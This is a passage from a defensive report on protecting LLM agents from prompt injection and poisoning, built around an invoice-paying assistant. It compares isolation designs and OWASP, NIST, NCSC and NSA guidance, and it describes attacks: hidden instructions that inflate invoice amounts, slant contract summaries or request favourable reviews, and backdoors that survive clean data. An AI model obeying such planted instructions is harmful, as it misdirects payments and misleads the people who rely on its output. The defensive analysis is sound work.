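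The action selector is the strictest pattern. The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results. Plan-then-execute lets the model see the results but not change the actions it has planned. Context minimisation removes the user's request before the model writes its answer, in case the request contained an injection. The six patterns also include the two-model design and CaMeL's method of writing a program.

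The remaining pattern, map-reduce, gives each document to a separate model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply it to an agent that has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. The model reading each file returns only whether it is an invoice, and a second step sends the matching files. At most, a malicious file can be wrongly classified as an invoice and sent, but its author could also get a file sent by submitting a real invoice. The model that writes the email must not read the files, because an injection in one of them could then change what it writes.

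Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an unsupervised agent to have at most two of these properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the developer must provide another reliable check.

The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but it also covers changes to records. An assistant that reads suppliers' mail, consults company files and creates payments therefore needs supervision even if it cannot send data out. The rule is easy to apply to an existing product, but it often leaves the final decision to a person, and Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning blindly.

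| Design | What it forbids | Work it rules out without a person's help |
|---|---|---|
| Two models | Outside text reaching the model with tools | Reading an email and doing whatever it asks |
| CaMeL | Steps missing from the original plan, and values that break a policy | Tasks whose next step becomes clear only from a document |
| FIDES | Consequential actions after the planner has read untrusted text | Paying a bill by following the instructions in a file |
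| Action selector | Results returning to the model | Answering questions about a document |
| Map-reduce | Free text passing from a document to the model that acts | Comparing the wording of two contracts |
| Rule of Two | Untrusted input, private access and outside action in one unsupervised session | Fully automatic payment of suppliers' invoices |

### A looser version in Chrome

CaMeL and the two-model design partly inspired the "User Alignment Critic" in Google Chrome's agent, according to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025). The agent's main planning model still reads web pages and chooses each action as it goes. The critic, a separate model, receives a description of the proposed action without the page's text, and vetoes the action if it does not serve the user's goal. Google Cloud also lists the critic among the protections for Chrome's auto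 browse feature.

This arrangement lets the agent respond to an unexpected login page, which CaMeL could not do in Li and colleagues' test. But it gives up CaMeL's guarantee, because an injection can still change the plan, and a model then has to catch the change. The critic cannot read hostile instructions on the page, but it has less information than the planner, so it may approve a payment to a false account if the user asked for a payment. Chrome therefore adds other controls, including limiting which websites the agent may use and asking the user to confirm purchases.

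### False values in permitted fields

All these designs must let some information from the document influence the result. Suppose the company ordered timber for 4,200 pounds, and a hidden instruction makes the quarantined model enter 4,900 on the form. None of the checks in the example would stop the payment, because the entry is a valid number, the plan calls for an amount from the invoice, and the money goes to the supplier's genuine account. A dishonest supplier could achieve the same result without a hidden instruction by printing 4,900 on the invoice. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* states formally that separating the models stops injected tool calls, but not injected content in a value that the plan uses.

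The company can check the amount, like the account number, against something the supplier cannot edit. A policy that compares the invoice with the purchase order will block a 4,900-pound payment for a 4,200-pound order. If the company tolerates differences of up to 2 per cent, the supplier can gain at most 84 pounds on this invoice. For bills without an order, the company can set a maximum for automatic payments. Tallam and Miller go further and suggest keeping values from uploaded files out of all irreversible actions unless someone with special authority grants an exception.

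These measures can reduce a potentially unlimited loss to a small, predictable one, but they need an independent record to check the document against. A company may have no such record for an emergency roof repair bill, and a record that does exist may be wrong. If an employee has already copied a false account number from a forged letter into the supplier's entry, CaMeL will tag the number as trusted and pay the attacker.

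Independent records help even less when the result is a piece of writing. Costa and colleagues note that an email could make the quarantined model produce an empty summary without breaking their policy. A slanted summary would be harder to notice. If a hidden instruction keeps a supplier contract's heavy late-payment penalty out of the summary, no company record shows what the summary should have contained. The hidden requests for favourable peer reviews could work the same way, because "accept" is a valid entry on a form that asks for a verdict. A hidden instruction could also copy itself into a report that a quarantined model drafts, as Måløy's did in Word.

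Here the harm comes from what a person does after reading the text, which a policy on the assistant's tools does not control. A misleading summary might give the accountant the attacker's telephone number for "confirming" new bank details. Meta explicitly excludes misinformation in an agent's answers from the scope of the Rule of Two.

Developers can reduce this risk by having the quarantined model quote the clause behind each statement and having code check that the quotation occurs in the contract. This would expose an invented clause but not an omitted one. A fixed form with a field for late-payment penalties would make an omitted penalty easier to notice, but the model could still enter "none", so someone would have to check the contract itself for a penalty before signing.

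## What public bodies and OWASP recommend

A company that cannot rebuild its assistant around a design like CaMeL still has to decide which controls to require from its developers and suppliers. It can find advice in four public documents, none of which is legally binding, although a customer can make compliance with any of them a condition of a contract.

The best-known guidance is the Top 10 for LLM Applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. OWASP (2026) released the third edition in early August 2026, replacing the 2025 one. Hundreds of security specialists contributed.

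*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks on AI systems and describes defences. NIST stresses that its guidance is voluntary. In a presentation, Vassilev describes the classification as "maintained annually", but in early December 2026 NIST's catalogue still listed the March 2025 edition, with no successor.

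The UK National Cyber Security Centre's statement is the December 2025 article by David C, one of its technical directors. Its recommendations are advice, though David C links them to a European standard on basic security for AI systems.

The fourth document, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI, and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. Digital Watch reports in *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance* that the NSA has also issued joint guidance on the wider AI supply chain, including software and outside services.

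OWASP's list covers injection, leaks, poisoning and supply-chain compromise. NIST's report does too, but its supply-chain section focuses on poisoned data and models rather than ordinary packages such as LiteLLM. David C covers injection and the resulting harm. The joint guidance covers poisoning, the data supply chain and protecting confidential data, but not prompt injection.

### How OWASP ranks the risks

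For the 2026 edition, OWASP added data on 7,714 incidents from public databases to its usual vote among specialists. Of these incidents, 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

Prompt injection ranks first and disclosure of sensitive information second. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs, is third. Supply chain risks and poisoning are fourth and fifth. Weaknesses in the retrieval index are ninth, and improper handling of the model's output, which includes automatic image requests like EchoLeak's, is tenth.

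Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made OWASP's top ten on incident numbers alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to stop injections, so few successful ones reach a public database. This may be true, but the incident data cannot confirm it, because the count would also be low if attackers rarely used the method or if victims failed to notice. Invicti therefore goes too far in concluding from the low numbers that the defences are working.

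The published weights do not fully explain the ranking either. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote and at best eleventh in the incidents, so a weighted average of the two ranks would have given it a score of at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Disclosure of sensitive information, which Invicti reports was the only entry where the vote and the incidents fully agreed, would have scored about 2 and ranked first. OWASP must have combined the evidence in some other way, so a company should not read the order as a measurement of its own risk.

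The specialists, by contrast, ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident ranking, so it rose from ninth place to seventh. This category includes mistakes made without an attacker. A company that pays the wrong account loses the money whether a forger planted the account number or the model misread it. OWASP recommends basing answers on authoritative, current sources and verifying claims before acting on them, which helps in both cases.

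### Why prompt injection has no structural fix

The NCSC once suggested that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). David C now considers the comparison dangerous because it encourages developers to expect the same kind of fix.

Suppose the furniture maker's website lets visitors search for products by name. A parameterised query keeps the visitor's entry separate from the site's command, so the database treats the entry only as a name to look up. If the entry contains a command, the database searches for a product with that name and finds nothing. This works for every possible entry, so nobody has to recognise the hostile ones.

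Other old flaws have similar fixes. Some ARM processors, for example, can tag areas of memory by purpose and enforce the tags. David C points out that all these fixes rely on a real difference in how the machine handles instructions and data. An LLM makes no such distinction, so a prompt has no equivalent of the blank. Training, marking and detection only add a distinction that the model does not enforce.

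David C therefore advises operators to treat prompt injection as a lasting risk and to limit the damage. If a business cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not be a good use for an LLM.

David C offers a forecast rather than a proof, writing that there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a complete fix. Newer models resist more attacks, but even a very low attack success rate is not a complete fix, which would have to work for every input. CaMeL comes closer to a parameterised query, but it protects the plan and not the wording of a summary.

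The history of SQL injection also suggests that a complete fix would not be enough. Researchers described the attack in the 1990s, but it peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Safer defaults spread only after a decade of breaches. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add AI to most of their software.

### Limiting what a misled model can do

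David C suggests judging the possible harm from an injection by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the model's tools. If the invoice assistant can release payments, the company should plan as if a forger could release them.

David C also recommends giving a model only a person's privileges while it processes that person's text, a rule that comes from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While reading the timber supplier's invoice, the assistant could do what the supplier is allowed to do, such as submit a bill, but could not search the company's price lists. The rule makes some useful work harder, such as comparing a client's email with confidential files. FIDES enforces a similar rule.

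OWASP gives much the same advice. According to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, OWASP starts its guidance on injection by admitting that no reliable prevention exists, and recommends checking for Willison's three conditions for data theft before deploying a system. In OWASP's announcement, Steve Wilson, who founded the list, calls for enforceable controls on what AI systems can access, decide and do. David C cites OWASP's list and both draw on Willison, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

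OWASP also advises developers to assume that users can discover a model's standing instructions, SC Media reports. Developers should therefore not put passwords in these instructions or rely on them alone to control access.

Sharing an index among several customers is another reason to search only the passages the user is permitted to see. HackerDNA explains that if the software searches everything and removes forbidden passages afterwards, the number of results and the response time can reveal something about another customer's documents, even though the user never receives them.

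### Keeping bad data out

In their joint guidance, the NSA and its partners advise organisations to get data from authoritative sources where possible, check hashes, and keep a signed record of where the data came from and how it changed. Anyone who revises a training dataset is advised to sign the new version. The agencies also want user feedback to meet the same security standards as training data, which would cover the clerks' corrections to misread invoices.

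This advice suits training data and the approved supplier record. It is harder to apply to an accounts mailbox, because a company cannot restrict its incoming invoices to authoritative sources.

Later research has weakened the case for two of the guidance's suggestions about poisoning. One is to add clean training data until it outnumbers a small set of poisoned examples. An experiment by Souly and colleagues, published five months after the guidance, showed that this gives little protection against a backdoor.

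The other suggestion is to monitor changes in a model's performance. A gradual decline is more likely to be data drift, a natural change in the documents the model receives, while an abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. Monitoring could catch crude poisoning, but a backdoor may cause neither.

### The advice at each stage

The table compares the recommendations for operators. The OWASP column also draws on Infosecurity Magazine and Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*. NIST's report has no column because it groups defences by type of attack, not by pipeline stage.

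| Stage | OWASP, 2026 | NCSC statement | Joint data guidance | How they compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Treat any outside text as a possible injection | Don't rely on blocking known phrases | Verify data before accepting it; store nothing suspicious | Differ on how far intake checks can be trusted |
| Parsing | Audit open-source tools | No advice | No specific advice | Little help with parser flaws |
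| Indexing | Check access rights before retrieval | No advice | Classify data, control access, record provenance | Agree on access control |
| Model input | Keep secrets out of hidden instructions | Mark outside text as data, as a partial measure | No advice on prompts | Compatible |
| Output | Validate it before other software uses it | No separate advice | Classify it at the same level as the input | Compatible |
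| Action | Few tools, narrow permissions, human approval for irreversible steps | Limit actions with ordinary code; reduce privileges | General access controls | OWASP and NCSC agree |
| Monitoring | Limit requests and spending | Log activity; respond to failed calls | Monitor inputs and outputs | Compatible, with different aims |
| Recovery | Recheck data; retrain or replace a poisoned model | No recovery plan | Plan for incidents; audit data that fails a signature check | Little practical detail |

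The largest gap in these recommendations is parsing, on which Tika's developers give more useful advice than the NCSC statement or the joint guidance. PyPI's recommendations on package updates are also more specific.

NIST's report is useful mainly for its common vocabulary. It classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goal. An injection in an invoice violates integrity if it changes the account number, privacy if it leaks the price list, and availability if it stops the assistant from working. A company and its suppliers can use these categories to compare incidents. NIST does not recommend how much risk to accept, because this depends on the organisation and the application.

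### The evidence behind the advice

All four documents contain more evidence about attacks than about how well the recommended controls work. The incidents OWASP cites show which problems reached public databases, but not whether companies that followed its advice had fewer of them. David C offers reasoning and links to research, including the CaMeL paper, but no measurements.

The joint guidance cites a 2023 investigation that found that poisoning a large web dataset through expired domains would often cost about 1,000 dollars. It gives no figures for the benefit of its ten recommended practices. NIST's report has the broadest base, with more than 300 cited works and discussions with experts, and it describes the limits of common defences. But it predates most of the cases and experiments of 2025 and 2026.

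### What to record

David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which could include the model's full input and output and its tool use. The operator first needs to know what normal use looks like. Failed tool calls deserve particular attention because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. If the payment software rejects payments to three unknown accounts after the assistant reads one sender's mail, staff may be able to block that sender before a fourth attempt.

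A log for tracing the effects of a planted document already shows who asked each question and which passages the model received. To help with other attacks, it should also contain:

- the versions of the model and its instructions that were in use
- the source and hash of each passage
- the full question and answer
- every tool call and outgoing request, including those the software refused
- who approved an action, and what the confirmation screen showed them.

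After a leak, the list of passages also helps establish the most that the attacker could have obtained, because an attack like EchoLeak can take only what is in the model's context. Without the list, the company might have to assume that the attacker obtained everything the employee could open.

### Privacy and retention

Logging full text creates a second archive of the retrieved passages. If staff ask 10,000 questions a day and the pipeline retrieves five passages for each, the log gains 50,000 passages a day, or 1.5 million in 30 days. Anyone who can search the log can read them, whatever the permissions on the original files. The questions can be sensitive too, such as when an employee asks about sick leave or how to report a manager. According to HackerDNA, OWASP warns that systems can leak data through logs, among other channels.

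The joint guidance recommends giving output the same classification as input. This rule is sensible for logs, where it means that an entry quoting the directors' pay file needs the same protection as the file.

A company can reduce the risk by logging only the passages' identifiers and hashes, and looking up the text during an investigation. The lookup fails if someone has since changed or deleted the document. As a compromise, the company can keep full copies of outside documents, which are more likely to contain an attack, and only references to internal ones. It still needs to store the model's answers for a time, because the model may not produce the same answer again.

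Neither David C nor the joint guidance sets a retention period. A company can estimate one from how long an attack might go unnoticed. If a supplier allows 60 days for payment and complains 30 days after that, a misdirected payment may go unnoticed for 90 days. The company might keep full text for 30 days, and identifiers, hashes and tool calls for a year. After 90 days it could no longer read the assistant's answer, but it could still find out which letter the assistant had retrieved. Records of training data may need to last longer, given Abtahi and colleagues' estimate of how long poisoning can go undetected.

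Privacy law may require the company to delete personal data sooner. Deleting it conflicts with the append-only record in the joint guidance, which is meant to stop anyone from removing entries, although the guidance includes an allowance for operators who may have to delete old material. The company could keep the text in separate storage and delete it there without breaking the permanent record of identifiers and hashes.

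Logs can also pass an injected instruction to another model, for example when security staff ask an AI assistant to summarise them. That assistant should therefore have no tools or outgoing connections. OWASP's 2026 edition also covers terminals that act on control codes in a model's output, so a log viewer should display such codes as plain text instead of acting on them.

### Responding to an incident

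The joint guidance lists incident response planning among the tasks of running an AI system but gives few instructions. It does tell developers to abort a training run and audit the whole database if the database fails its certificate check.

The first step depends on the attack. After an injection, the operator should disable the tool or outgoing connection that the attacker used, which limits further harm while staff look for the document that carried the injection. After a package compromise like LiteLLM's, the operator has to isolate the affected machine and then replace its credentials. If a model may be poisoned, the operator should take it out of use or return to an earlier version.

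The plan should name the people who may switch the assistant off, including at night, and explain how staff will work without it. An accounts department that has no other way to pay its suppliers will hesitate to turn the assistant off. Staff should also suspend the automatic deletion of relevant logs before they start cleaning up. Otherwise a 30-day retention limit could erase the evidence while they are investigating.
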